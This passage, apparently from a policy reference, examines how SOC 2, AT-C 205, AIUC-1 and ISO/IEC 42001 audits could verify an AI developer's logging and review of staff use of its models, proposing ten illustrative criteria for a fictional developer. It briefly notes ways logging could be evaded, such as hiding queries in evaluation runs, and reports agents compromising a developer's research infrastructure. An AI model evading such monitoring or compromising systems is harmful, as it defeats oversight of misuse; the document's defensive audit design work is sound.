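> We examined Larkfield's description of its company-wide cybersecurity risk management program, and whether the program's controls were effective during 2027 in achieving Larkfield's cybersecurity objectives. Those objectives include recording every use of model weights on any system Larkfield operates or rents, and detecting use by unauthorized people.

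The cluster is now in scope whatever Larkfield's plans for the model. The auditor would test whether the controls recorded sessions like the researcher's, but the stated objectives would not require anyone to read the records. Larkfield could add an objective about reviewing authorized use. But the more objectives of this kind it added, the less the report would be about cybersecurity, and the auditor might reasonably suggest a separate examination.

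**Separate examination under AT-C 205**

> We examined Larkfield's assertion that, from January 1 to December 31, 2027, its controls created a usage record for every internal use of every Larkfield model, kept each record for two years, and sent the records to someone outside the user's chain of command for review, in accordance with the criteria in Appendix A. The assertion covers staff, executives, contractors and the agents they start, and every access path in Appendix B. We did not examine whether any particular use was proper or whether the models are safe.

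This scope includes the researcher and the executive, and nobody has to argue about what counts as a service. Its weakness is that someone would have to write the criteria in Appendix A from scratch and persuade an auditor that they were suitable, whereas thousands of auditors already know the SOC 2 criteria.

The separate examination is the best choice for outsiders who want to know about insider misuse. If the same firm did both examinations, it could reuse much of its SOC 2 evidence on how Larkfield creates accounts and removes access, provided that both covered the same systems and dates. SOC 2+ makes more sense for a developer that is reporting mainly to its customers or wants to test the criteria on a smaller set of models.

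### AIUC-1 and the AICPA's joint offering

The AICPA recently backed a set of AI criteria that includes a logging requirement. Bramwell (2026) reported on October 19, in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, that the AICPA had partnered with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) on a certification covering business risk from AI systems and agents. The certification combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, the company's standard for AI agents. It is still being piloted, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

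AIUC certifies, audits and insures AI agents. KPMG, which has obtained an AIUC-1 certificate for one of its platforms, says that AIUC's founders include experts from Anthropic and that the Cloud Security Alliance helped develop the AIUC-1 standard. Schellman (2026), an attestation firm, became the first authorized AIUC-1 auditor in February. In June the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) added the certification to its public registry, STAR. A certified company undergoes adversarial testing every quarter and a review of its controls every year.

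The logging requirement, E015, is mandatory according to myctrl.tools' *Log model activity*, a third-party copy. A company should capture details such as inputs, processing steps, outputs and metadata to help people investigate incidents, audit AI systems and explain their behavior. AIUC-1's *Accountability*, an unofficial summary, adds tamper-evident storage and controlled retention. E015 therefore covers much of what a usage record should contain, and the AICPA's involvement may make accountants more comfortable testing it.

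The typical evidence for E015 is weaker, and includes a screenshot of the logging code or configuration showing what the system captures. A screenshot can show that a particular agent records its inputs and outputs, but not that every agent does or that anyone reads the logs. Auditors may do more in practice. Sensiba, an accounting firm provisionally accredited to audit against AIUC-1, describes auditors reviewing production code, configurations and logs.

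The larger problem is scope, because auditors evaluate specific agent deployments, as Sigman (2026) explains in *What is AIUC-1?*. A frontier developer could presumably have its internal coding agent certified, which would be a real advance because agents account for so much internal use. But that certification wouldn't cover a researcher's use of weights loaded directly onto a cluster, and E015 by itself wouldn't require the developer to have an executive's sessions independently examined.

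It is also too early to know how rigorous AIUC-1 audits will be. Zeltser, a security executive who has written about compliance certifications since before SOC 2, thinks the rigor of each new certification takes several cycles to settle, as auditors compete, vendors learn and buyers become more careful. AIUC-1 is at the beginning of that process. A developer writing criteria for internal model use could still borrow from E015 now.

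### The proposed 2027 criteria

On October 28, 2026, the AICPA published a draft revision of the trust services criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that comments are open until January 15, 2027. If the AICPA approves the revision, it will apply to engagements starting on or after December 31, 2027, and companies will be able to adopt it early.

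The draft would merge overlapping criteria, remove some and add others. It also has new "points of focus", which are considerations that help a company and its auditor decide whether the controls meet a criterion. Some of these cover AI governance, model monitoring, training data management, protection against data poisoning, prompt manipulation, the risks of automated decisions and disclosure of which outputs AI produced.

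Some of these topics could cover a developer's internal use of its models, though none is specifically about it. If an employee's agent changes the code of the customer platform, an auditor considering AI governance might well ask who approved the agent and what it did. "Model monitoring" could include monitoring how staff use a model, but it could equally mean checking that the model's answers remain accurate. Prompt manipulation and data poisoning are mainly about attacks on a model, and disclosure of AI-generated outputs is about what users should know.

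The points of focus also have limited force. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* notes that a company's controls don't have to address every one, as long as they materially meet the criteria. According to EY (2022), the AICPA updated the points of focus in its 2022 revision without changing the criteria companies must meet.

The new points of focus also would not automatically widen the examination. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting* treats AI as something that may be relevant to the system, the service commitments or the system requirements. A training cluster outside all three would remain outside the examination in 2028. KPMG also expects the AICPA to design the new criteria specifically for SOC 2 and SOC 3, a shorter report for the general public. Auditors currently use the trust services criteria for SOC for Cybersecurity examinations as well, so a developer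 planning one should ask its auditor which criteria will apply after the change.

A second proposal may offer a better opportunity. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported on November 17 that the AICPA was also seeking comments on the criteria for describing a system. People who want more openness about internal model use could ask that the criteria require an AI developer to state whether its description covers its own staff's use of the models it sells, and which access paths it leaves out. The developer wouldn't need to log anything new, but a customer reading the report would know that the auditor hadn't looked at the training cluster.

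## What an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does and does not establish

Some AI developers already undergo audits against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, published in December 2023. These audits end in a certificate rather than an accountant's report. A developer could write rules about internal model use into its management system, and the certifier would then have a reason to check them, but outsiders would learn very little about those rules from the certificate.

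### What the standard requires

A management system is the set of policies, objectives and processes an organization uses to run part of its work. The organization decides what the system covers. A certification body then checks that the system conforms to the standard and continues to work.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024) is India's word-for-word adoption of ISO/IEC 42001. Under clause 4.3, the organization sets the boundaries of its AI management system. Under clause 6.1.3, it chooses controls to deal with the AI risks it has identified, then compares them with the 38 reference controls in Annex A to check that it hasn't missed a necessary one. It can leave out reference controls it doesn't need and add its own.

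The organization lists the necessary controls in a statement of applicability and gives its reasons for including or excluding controls. It may exclude a control because its own risk assessment found it unnecessary. The certificate probably won't show whether a developer has committed to logging its staff's use of models, so anyone who wants to know would need to ask for the statement.

This flexibility lets the same standard work for a hospital, a bank and an AI developer. It also means two certified developers may have quite different rules.

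### The certification cycle

Certifiers of management systems follow a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets a three-year certification cycle. In stage 1, the auditors read the company's documents, including its scope and statement of applicability, and judge whether the company is ready for a full audit. In stage 2, they interview staff and sample records to check whether the company does what the documents describe. The company must correct any major nonconformity (a serious failure to meet a requirement) before it can get a certificate, but for a minor one it needs only an acceptable plan for correcting it.

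The auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers part of the system. Before the three years end, they carry out a recertification audit of the whole system.

An accreditation body checks the certifiers, so customers don't have to take their competence on trust. For example, the ANSI National Accreditation Board accredits Schellman, which issued Anthropic's certificate.

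In July 2025, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for certifiers that audit AI management systems (ISO/IEC, 2025). Quinn reported that the British Standards Institution (BSI) presented it as a way to avoid a "wild west" of unchecked auditors. Anthropic had announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate six months earlier.

To prevent conflicts of interest, the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) bars certifiers from advising their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. Certifiers also may not carry out these clients' internal audits, even under another name. They may point out room for improvement but not recommend specific solutions.

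The audit team must also understand the client's technical area, such as natural language processing, but a team could know language models well and still not know how to find a cluster job that bypassed the log. The time allowed for the audit depends partly on how many people work on the client's AI systems, which is a questionable measure for a company where each researcher runs several agents at once.

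### The controls nearest to usage records

Five of the reference controls in Annex A come close to covering usage records. Annex B gives guidance on each of them.

| Control | What the organization must do | Related guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.6, operation and monitoring | Define and document what ongoing operation requires, including at least system and performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support | Consider whether unanticipated uses are appropriate |
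| A.6.2.8, recording of event logs | Determine in which phases of the life cycle to keep event logs, but "at the minimum when the AI system is in use" | Logs can include the time of each use, the data the system worked on, and outputs outside the intended range |
| A.9.2, processes for responsible use | Define and document these processes | They can include required approvals |
| A.9.3, objectives for responsible use | Identify and document these objectives | They can include accountability and safety |
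| A.9.4, intended use | Ensure that use follows the system's intended uses and documentation | Keep event logs or other documents that can show this |

Control A.6.2.8 comes closest to covering usage records, but a log that followed its guidance could still fall well short of one. The suggested contents don't include the user, the access path, the model version or ordinary outputs. Such a log might help an engineer diagnose a model failure, but it wouldn't show who had been using the model.

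The standard is also loose about log retention and review. The guidance suggests keeping logs for as long as the system's intended use requires, within the organization's own retention policies, so a developer with a 30-day policy could delete all its logs on day 31 and still conform. A different control, A.6.2.7, lists log review as something that technical documentation can include.

The guidance in Annex B is optional. An organization can modify it or implement a control in its own way without having to justify that choice in the statement of applicability.

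The monitoring in A.6.2.6 mostly checks whether a system works properly. A.9.4, which covers intended use, is more relevant to insider misuse, but the developer usually writes the description of that use. If the developer documents a research model's intended use only as "internal research and company business", an auditor would struggle to show that an executive had gone beyond it.

A.3.3, which requires a process for reporting concerns, may be more useful against a powerful insider than any of the five. Its guidance calls for anonymous or confidential reporting, protection from reprisals, and investigators with suitable powers. An employee who noticed a colleague's suspicious sessions would at least have a way to report them.

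### Whether the controls bind a developer's own use

ISO/IEC 42001 does not exempt unreleased models or a developer's own use of them. The standard applies to organizations that develop, provide or use AI systems, and its guidance on responsible use covers systems an organization built itself. But three decisions by the developer determine whether the logging control applies to a particular session.

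The developer decides whether the research cluster is within the scope of the management system, and whether A.6.2.8, the control on event logs, is necessary. It also decides which phases of the life cycle need logs, but the control requires them at least when a system is "in use".

It would be hard to argue that a coding agent staff rely on every day isn't in use. The case is less clear for a half-trained model that a researcher tries out for an hour. The developer could call this development rather than use, and the guidance on A.6.2.8 lends that reading some support because it refers to systems that the organization "deploys". On that reading, the developer could choose not to log the session.

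An auditor doesn't have to accept every choice a developer makes. The developer's risk assessment must consider consequences for individuals and societies, and its impact assessment must consider foreseeable misuse. If the developer rated insider misuse as a serious risk and then excluded every control that might detect it, the auditor should ask why. The auditor would have less basis for questioning the developer if it had left the research cluster out of scope from the beginning.

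A narrow scope can also change who is responsible. The standard assigns many duties to "top management", which it defines as the people who run the part of the organization within scope (ISO/IEC, 2023). If the management system covers only the commercial API, these duties could fall to the head of that business instead of the chief executive.

### Who holds certificates

At least two frontier developers hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Anthropic lists the standard among its credentials in an article about commercial products such as Claude for Work and its API, but this doesn't prove that the certificate covers only those products. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives the date October 21, 2025, and a general description of the standard, but does not state the certificate's scope. Customers can request the compliance documents through Anthropic's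 Trust Portal.

Microsoft says one of its ISO/IEC 42001 certificates covers "Azure AI Foundry Models and Microsoft Security Copilot", and Microsoft (2025) announced another for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Business Chat. These are products for customers, and neither description mentions Microsoft researchers' use of unreleased models.

OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on July 28, shows which products are covered by SOC 2 Type 2 and by two ISO/IEC standards, one for information security and one for privacy. It does not list ISO/IEC 42001.

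### Certificate and examination report compared

The certificate is a much shorter document than an accountant's examination report, and it answers a different question.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Examination report |
|---|---|---|
| **Period covered** | Normally valid for three years from the decision to certify, if the company passes its surveillance audits | A stated past period, often a year |
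| **Description of tests** | None on the certificate; the client receives an audit report | A list in a SOC 2 Type 2 report; optional under AT-C 205 |
| **Disclosure of exceptions** | None on the certificate | In a SOC 2 Type 2 report, listed even if the opinion is favorable; under AT-C 205, material failures affect the opinion |
| **Freedom to add criteria** | The company can add its own controls, but the certificate is still for conformity with ISO/IEC 42001 | The report can name criteria written for usage records and give an opinion on them |

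The difference in disclosure matters most to an outsider. Suppose an auditor picks 40 sessions on a training cluster and finds that nobody reviewed three of them. A SOC 2 Type 2 report that covered this control would list the three failures. A certifier would probably record a nonconformity and follow up on the correction, but the certificate would look the same as if all 40 had passed. The certifier's approach may fix the problem just as well, but the public wouldn't learn about it.

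A certified company can make its audit report available along with its certificate, as Microsoft does for Microsoft 365 on its Service Trust Portal. A developer that wanted credit for its logging could do the same.

### Adding logging rules to the management system

Larkfield AI, the fictional developer from the SOC 2 examples, could bring internal model use into its management system without waiting for anyone to change the standard. It would begin with the scope:

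> The development, provision and internal use of all Larkfield models, on every system that Larkfield operates or rents.

Larkfield's risk assessment would then record that an employee or executive could misuse an unreleased model and harm people outside the company. No control in Annex A specifically requires a record of who used which model, so Larkfield would add its own to the statement of applicability:

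> **L.1** Every internal use of a Larkfield model creates a usage record that names the person responsible. Larkfield keeps each record for two years. Someone outside the user's chain of command reviews a sample every month.

This is a sketch, and an auditor would want much more precise wording. Larkfield could borrow some of that wording from two draft standards on AI logging described by VDE, a German technical association. The drafts are meant to help providers of high-risk AI systems comply with the EU's AI Act, and they cover topics such as how to make log entries traceable. Larkfield would have to adapt them to its own staff's use of models.

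Once L.1 is in the statement of applicability, clause 8.1 requires Larkfield to implement it and monitor whether it works. Larkfield should also designate its usage records as "documented information", the standard's term for information that an organization must control. Clause 7.5.3 would then require Larkfield to protect the records against improper use and loss of integrity, and to address how long it keeps them.

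Larkfield's internal auditors would test L.1 first. Clause 9.2 requires internal audits against the organization's own requirements as well as the standard's. Larkfield could hire an outside firm other than the certifier to do them. The results go to "relevant managers", one of whom might be under suspicion, so Larkfield should also send them to its independent directors.

The certifier would read L.1 in stage 1 and could test it in stage 2, perhaps by choosing some cluster jobs and asking for the matching records. If no records existed, Larkfield would have broken its own rule, and the auditor could raise a nonconformity. Clause 10.2 would then require Larkfield to look for the cause and check for similar gaps elsewhere. That check is valuable because a team that forgot to log one cluster may well have forgotten another.

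But L.1 would be one of perhaps 40 controls, and the certifier also has to examine training data, suppliers, impact assessments and more. It might spend an afternoon on L.1 in the first year and skip it in the second. An auditor who examined only usage records could spend weeks on them.

Someone who saw only the certificate wouldn't know that L.1 existed, let alone how many sessions the certifier had tested or whether any belonged to the chief executive. Larkfield could drop L.1 the following year, give a reason in its statement of applicability, and keep its certificate. For L.1 to be useful to outsiders, Larkfield would have to publish the statement of applicability and the audit reports, and promise to announce any change to the control.

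### The case for certification

Certification still has advantages. It is already available, whereas nobody has yet agreed on criteria for examining usage records, and it is recognized in many countries. According to *AI management standard*, from the Estonian standards body EVS, ISO/IEC 42001 is now also a European standard, although it doesn't replace any law. Singapore has adopted the rules for certifiers as *SS ISO/IEC 42006* (Singapore Standards eShop, 2025). A developer with offices and customers on several continents could find certification more useful than a report under American accounting standards.

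The repeated visits are also useful, because a developer could otherwise commission one examination, publicize the result and never commission another. A certified developer has to let the auditors back in every year or lose its certificate, and they will check what it did about the problems they found last time. The certifier can also suspend or withdraw the certificate, or reduce its scope.

A certification audit also covers the organization that keeps the log. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organization to provide the necessary resources and to reassess its risks at planned intervals and when significant changes occur. An examination limited to usage records might show that reviewers did their work all year, but it would not cover whether they had enough staff or whether anyone had reconsidered the risks after agents began to do most of the coding.

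A developer serious about logging internal model use should therefore put the rules in its management system, whether or not it plans an examination. If it does want one, its internal audits would give management much of the evidence it needs to sign an assertion. The certificate is a poor substitute for the examination because outsiders worried about insider misuse need to know which access paths an auditor tested and what went wrong.

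## Writing criteria that an auditor can test

Before an auditor can examine a developer's usage records, someone has to write criteria for what the records should look like. Nobody appears to have published any yet. The attestation standards set tests that all criteria must pass, but they don't supply the criteria themselves. According to a Journal of Accountancy article on an earlier version of the American standards, an auditor who finds a client's criteria unsuitable should decline the engagement.

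### What makes criteria suitable

AT-C 105 requires criteria to be relevant, objective, measurable and complete. Linford & Co's *Defining Suitable Criteria in an Audit Engagement*, an audit firm's guide, lists the same four, and PCAOB's *AT Section 101 Attest Engagements* defines them in the AICPA's older wording. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard, has five attributes that largely overlap with these four.

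| AT-C 105 | ISAE 3000 | What to ask about criteria for usage records |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Relevance | Would the result help a reader decide how far to trust the developer's records? |
| Objectivity | Neutrality | Could the developer tilt the result by choosing what counts? |
| Measurability | Reliability | Would two competent auditors looking at the same logs reach similar results? |
| Completeness | Completeness | Do the criteria leave out anything that would change a reader's mind? |
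| (no separate test) | Understandability | Would a reader know what the result means? |

The older American definition of relevance requires criteria to be relevant to the subject matter. The international standard, ISAE 3000, also requires the result to help the intended users make decisions. The number of prompts staff send each day is relevant to internal model use, but it wouldn't help a regulator decide whether to believe the logs.

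The PCAOB text allows measurable criteria to be qualitative and allows for some disagreement among auditors. But criteria that are too vague for an examination are also too vague for a review, so a developer couldn't solve the problem by choosing a review, which provides less assurance.

Readers must also be able to obtain the criteria. The developer can publish them or include them in its assertion, or the auditor can print them in the report. If only some readers have access to the criteria, the auditor has to restrict the report to those readers. A developer that wants a public report can still hide some details of its logging from attackers, such as the location of its log servers, but it has to make the criteria public.

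### Repairing a weak criterion

Suppose Larkfield AI, the fictional developer from the earlier examples, proposed this criterion:

> Internal use is appropriately monitored.

The criterion is about the right subject, so it is relevant in the American sense, but it fails nearly every other test. One auditor might take "monitored" to mean that software scans for attacks, and another might expect a person to read the sessions. "Appropriately" leaves Larkfield to set the standard, so it could describe whatever it already does as appropriate. The criterion omits retention and which models and people it covers. A member of the public might think somebody watches everything. ISAE 3000 rules out "vague descriptions of expectations".

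Larkfield might try again with numbers:

> Larkfield records 99% of sessions in its chat tool and reviews 1% of them every month.

Two auditors would now probably get the same answer. But this version is worse in one respect, because it looks rigorous while leaving out the internal API, the agents and the cluster. It would also let Larkfield choose which 1% to review and let users review their own sessions. Under ISAE 3000, criteria written for a particular engagement are unsuitable if the resulting report would mislead the report's intended users, as a clean opinion based on this criterion probably would.

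The underlying mistake is trying to cover everything in one sentence. Logging, retention and review need separate criteria, so the next version deals only with review:

> Each month, a reviewer outside the user's reporting line reads a random sample of at least 400 sessions, drawn from every access path in Larkfield's inventory, and every session with a warning sign listed in Appendix C. The reviewer records a conclusion on each session within 10 working days.

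An auditor can test every part of this criterion, and random selection prevents Larkfield from choosing only harmless sessions. If one session in 100 broke company rules, a random sample of 400 would include at least one of them about 98% of the time. The sample would almost certainly miss a single bad session among millions, so the criterion also covers warning signs. Publishing the exact triggers for these would help an insider avoid them. Appendix C could instead list kinds of behavior, such as asking a model how to get around the company's logging, and Larkfield could show the exact triggers only to the auditor.

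### Ten illustrative criteria

The criteria below are examples written for this reference, and no standard or law contains them. The numbers are starting points for a developer and its readers to debate. In these criteria, a session means one conversation or one agent run, including any agents that run starts.

| | Criterion | Threshold | Evidence it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Inventory** | The developer lists every model its staff can run and every access path to it. | An entry before first use; no unlisted paths | The list, compared with cluster, network and cloud-billing records |
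| **2. Attribution** | Every session record names the person who started the session and anyone that person was acting for. | Every session; no shared accounts | Login records; agent runs traced back to a person |
| **3. Content** | Each usage record contains the time, person, model version, access path, safeguards in force, input, output and any commands an agent ran. | All fields in 99.9% of records; person, time and model version in every record | The record format; test sessions whose content the auditor already knows |
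| **4. Completeness** | Every session on a listed access path leaves a usage record. | 99.9% of sessions and of computing time on each path, each month; an explanation of every gap within 10 working days | A comparison with a separate trace of model use |
| **5. Retention** | The developer keeps each record for two years, or longer if an investigation needs it. | No earlier deletion unless the law requires it | Old records produced on request; the deletion history |
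| **6. Protection** | Nobody can change or delete a record alone. Every change, and every reading of a transcript, leaves its own entry. | No untraceable changes; a second copy under different administrators within an hour | Lists of permissions; a comparison of the two copies |
| **7. Review** | A reviewer outside the user's reporting line reads a random sample of sessions and all those with listed warning signs. | At least 400 random sessions a month; a conclusion within 10 working days | Review files; organization charts |
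| **8. Executives** | Criteria 2 to 7 apply equally to executives and log administrators. A reviewer who answers to independent directors reads their sessions. | 25 sessions per person per quarter, or all of them if there are fewer | A list of these people, compared with the review files |
| **9. Exemptions** | A session can skip logging or review only under a written exemption that two people outside the user's reporting line approved beforehand. | 30 days at most; independent directors approve any exemption for an executive | The exemption register, compared with gaps in the log |
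| **10. Escalation** | The developer reports altered records, unlisted access paths and suspected misuse by executives to a committee of independent directors. | Within five working days, without going through the person concerned | Incident files; committee minutes |

The inventory comes first because a developer could log every session on the paths it lists and still miss a path it left out. But the rule also has to be practical for researchers. A training run saves many intermediate versions of a model, and nobody will register each one by hand. The developer could instead register the run once and have that entry cover every version the run produces.

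Records must attribute usage to a person because an account name may lead only to an agent or a shared script. Scheduled jobs also need a named owner, and a new one when that owner leaves. The criterion includes "anyone that person was acting for" because a chief executive might ask an assistant to run the session. The entry could still be false, but only if the assistant lied.

The threshold for completeness applies to each access path separately. Otherwise, if a cluster accounted for 0.05% of all sessions, a developer could log none of that cluster's sessions and still record 99.95% of use across the company. OpenAI's 99.9% coverage of its internal coding traffic suggests that the threshold can be met on a busy path, though this may be much harder on a cluster where researchers write their own scripts.

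How long a developer keeps records affects the audit as well as any later investigation. The IAASB mentions a company's document retention policy as one reason evidence may not be available. If a developer keeps records for 90 days, an auditor who arrives in January can examine only the last few months of the previous year. In the first year of a two-year retention policy, no record will be old enough to delete, so the auditor can only check that nobody has deleted any early.

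Treating executives equally requires more than giving their sessions the same odds of selection as everyone else's. If 20 executives accounted for one session in 1,000, the monthly sample of 400 would include about five of their sessions a year in total. Criterion 8 would raise that to as many as 2,000. The criterion also covers log administrators because they are in the best position to hide something.

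Some exemptions are legitimate. For example, a security team might need to use a model without logging to test whether it can detect unlogged use. An exemption from review is easier to justify than an exemption from logging, because the records still exist and someone can read them later if a suspicion arises.

### Full transcripts or metadata

Criterion 3 requires full transcripts, although a developer might reasonably prefer to keep only metadata, such as who used which model, when and for how long. With only metadata, an auditor couldn't tell whether a researcher who ran an unreleased model for nine hours on a Saturday was fixing a bug or looking for weaknesses in a government's network.

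But a store of every transcript would be valuable to a thief because it would contain research secrets, unpatched security holes and perhaps customers' data. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off for a developer's own auditors, whose access to technical information such as logs improves assurance but increases the security risk. It lists options including tiers of access, "clean rooms" and limits on how long auditors have access and how much they can retrieve.

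The developer should keep the transcripts and restrict who can open them. Reviewers could work from metadata and open a transcript only if the session is in the sample or shows a warning sign. An outside auditor could read transcripts on the developer's premises, on a machine that can't copy them. Keeping only metadata would be cheaper and safer, but a reviewer would then be unlikely to recognize misuse by an authorized user.

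### Staff privacy and legal privilege

Some employees will ask chatbots at work about illnesses, pay and problems with their managers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires employers to keep only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it. A German works council would normally have a say in a system that could monitor employees. A developer with European staff might therefore need a shorter retention period for some records, and should state this in the criteria instead of quietly deleting them.

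Logs designed to restrain powerful insiders could also help them. An employee might use a model to draft a complaint about the chief executive, who could then read it in the logs. Criterion 6 therefore requires an entry whenever someone reads a transcript, but executives shouldn't be able to search the logs at all.

The criteria could also exclude staff use of a released product through personal accounts, with the same safeguards as everyone else. Such use gives employees no power that the public lacks, and excluding it lets staff ask questions privately. The exclusion should end as soon as an employee gets a different model, weaker safeguards or access to company systems.

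Legal privilege is harder to deal with. In the United States, a company can usually keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court, but it may lose that protection by showing them to an outsider, such as an auditor. Legal staff use models heavily, so this could affect many records. The developer could give the auditor metadata for privileged sessions and hire an independent law firm to review the transcripts.

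Anyone who can label a session privileged can keep it from the auditor. Users therefore shouldn't label their own sessions, and copying in a lawyer shouldn't be enough to qualify a session for the label. The independent law firm could check a sample of labels, and the developer could tell the board committee how many privileged sessions each executive had. The committee could then ask about sudden increases, such as a chief executive's total tripling.

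### Training and evaluation runs

A model also runs while the developer trains and tests it. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks repeatedly, and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. If every attempt counted as a session, these attempts would make up almost all of the log and the monthly sample.

However, leaving out training and evaluation altogether would be a mistake. In July 2026, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. An exclusion would also be easy to exploit. A researcher could hide five real questions about breaking into a government network in a 10,000-question test, then read those five answers.

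A sensible compromise is to treat each training or evaluation run as one session with a shorter kind of record. The record would list who started the run, its purpose and the model version, along with every question put to the model. The developer could keep only a random sample of the answers, because they take up far more space. The reviewer would check whether the questions fit the stated purpose.

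The full requirements would apply again if the model could reach anything outside its sealed environment, such as the internet or the company's code, or if somebody used its answers for anything besides training or evaluating models. A researcher couldn't avoid the requirements by renaming the job, because both conditions depend on what the model can reach and where its output goes.

### How much unlogged use is material

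A developer that logs 99.85% of sessions on one path has missed the 99.9% threshold. The auditor must still judge whether the shortfall is material, meaning serious enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the report.

Accountants are used to judging materiality in terms of money. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Discussion Paper Prepares CPAs Making Professional Judgments on Attestation Materiality* (2020) describes the AICPA's nonauthoritative guidance for subjects that numbers capture poorly. Usage records fall between the two, because an auditor may be able to count the missing sessions but can't tell what anyone asked in them.

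If a developer's staff run 40 million sessions a year and the chief executive runs 2,000 of them, the chief executive accounts for 0.005% of the total. An auditor who treated any omission below 0.1% as immaterial could accept records that were missing up to 40,000 sessions, enough to hide a full year of use by 20 such executives.

Counting sessions also gives a one-line question the same weight as a two-day agent run, so criterion 4 measures computing time as well. Computing time alone would give almost no weight to a short conversation about how to pressure a legislator.

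The auditor should therefore combine a percentage with a list of gaps that are material at any size:

- a gap or alteration that somebody created deliberately
- an access path that staff knew about and left off the inventory
- unlogged use of a model without safeguards, unless a valid exemption covers it
- missing records for an executive or log administrator that an ordinary technical failure doesn't explain

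Other losses could be immaterial if they made up no more than 0.1% of sessions and computing time on a path, the developer noticed them, and they fell on users more or less at random. A storage failure that destroyed six hours of records, about 0.07% of a year, would use up most of that allowance. The list is strict, but it fits the IAASB's definition of a misstatement, which includes omissions and both qualitative and quantitative errors.

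The developer should publish this list with the criteria. The auditor would still decide what is material, but readers could see what kinds of gap the developer considers serious.

### Who should write the criteria

The standards allow almost anyone to write criteria. The author's identity affects how much work the auditor must do before relying on them.

| Author | Main advantage | Main weakness | How the auditor treats the criteria |
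|---|---|---|---|
| **The developer** | Knows its own systems and can start now | Can set standards it already meets | Tests them against every attribute |
| **A standards body** | Consults the public and allows comparison between developers | Takes years and may not understand training clusters | Ordinarily accepts them if they followed due process and are relevant |
| **A regulator** | Can make every developer use them | Usually needs a legal mandate, and may be slow to revise them | Presumes them suitable unless something suggests otherwise |
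| **A group of users**, such as customers, insurers and outside researchers | Knows what readers want to find out | May ask for things nobody can measure | Tests them, but has more reason to think the engagement serves a real purpose |

The AICPA's stablecoin criteria show how a professional body can do this for a new subject. A stablecoin is a digital token designed to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar, and backed by assets its issuer holds. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA seeks comments on criteria for stablecoins* covered the first draft, which an AICPA committee issued in December 2023. Part I, which followed in March 2025, sets out how an issuer should report its tokens and the assets behind them at a particular moment. The AICPA called it the first available framework for stablecoin issuers' reports.

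Part II is closer to what usage records need, because it covers controls over a period. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA proposes controls framework for stablecoin issuers* lists eight control areas in the June 2025 draft, including token creation, key management, vendor oversight and general IT controls. AICPA (2026) announced the final version in January, with control objectives and guidance for both issuers and auditors. Both parts are available to anyone with a free account on the page for AICPA's *2025 Criteria for Stablecoin Reporting* (2026).

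The whole process took about 25 months. The AICPA published its first draft some 19 months before the GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law, passed in July 2025, so it didn't wait for Congress to create a requirement. In *AICPA urges use of its stablecoin criteria in GENIUS Act rulemaking* (Journal of Accountancy), the AICPA says issuers already use the criteria to prepare monthly reserve reports. EY (2026) told the federal bank regulator that the criteria provide suitable guidelines for examinations. EY and the AICPA's members stand to gain from more examinations, so their praise is weaker evidence than the issuers' use of the criteria.

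Stablecoins were probably an easier subject than internal model use. Anyone can count tokens on a public blockchain, and a bank can confirm how much money an issuer holds there, but AI developers hold most of the evidence of their internal model use. Stablecoin issuers also had an obvious reason to reassure holders, who would otherwise rush to redeem their tokens.

The stablecoin debate also suggests how a regulator and a professional body could divide the work of writing criteria. Ho's *Accounting organizations urge banking agencies to specify AICPA standards for monthly exam* reports that the AICPA wants regulators to start from its criteria, with legal requirements added to management's assertion. The Center for Audit Quality noted that the proposed monthly examinations might cover only the reserve report and not other rules about reserves. A law on usage records could leave a similar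 gap if it required an examination without specifying which of its logging rules the auditor should test.

The best way to begin is for one developer to draft criteria for usage records with some of the outsiders who would read the report, then publish the draft and respond to comments. Once an auditor had tried the criteria, the AICPA could take over. Its existing general criteria for describing a set of data and evaluating its integrity, which Deloitte lists, might save some of the work of writing criteria for the records themselves. Gomez and colleagues judge that logging and access controls change more slowly than models do, so a two-year process would be tolerable. Agent tools are an exception, so the criteria should refer to access paths in general rather than to particular products.

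### Would a developer just write criteria it already meets?

A developer might well set a criterion like the warehouse firm's 20-degree limit, such as requiring 30 days of retention and a review of chat sessions only.

The standards make it harder for a developer to narrow the audit by writing its own criteria. The auditor has to evaluate those criteria, which would probably fail the completeness test if they omitted use on the cluster or by executives. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor asked to report on only one part of a larger subject may also need to consider whether the company is leaving out more significant parts with worse results. Even narrow criteria have to be available to readers, who can see that they cover only the chat tool.

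These protections depend heavily on an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays. The standards also allow honest disagreement about which criteria to use. In the PCAOB text's example, one company might measure customer satisfaction by whether it resolved every complaint to the customer's satisfaction, and another by how many customers bought again within three months. Both measures can be suitable, and a company with many complaints but loyal customers would have reason to choose the second. Similarly, a developer with excellent logs and few reviewers could choose suitable criteria that mostly concern logging.

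Involving the intended users in drafting the criteria is a better safeguard. ISAE 3000 treats an engagement as more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users helped select the criteria, and says it is desirable for the users or the party hiring the auditor to acknowledge that custom criteria suit the users' purposes. Only the users' acknowledgment would provide much assurance here, since the developer would probably hire the auditor. A developer could ask its independent directors, several large customers and the researchers already assessing its models to sign the acknowledgment. It could then publish the objections of anyone who refused.

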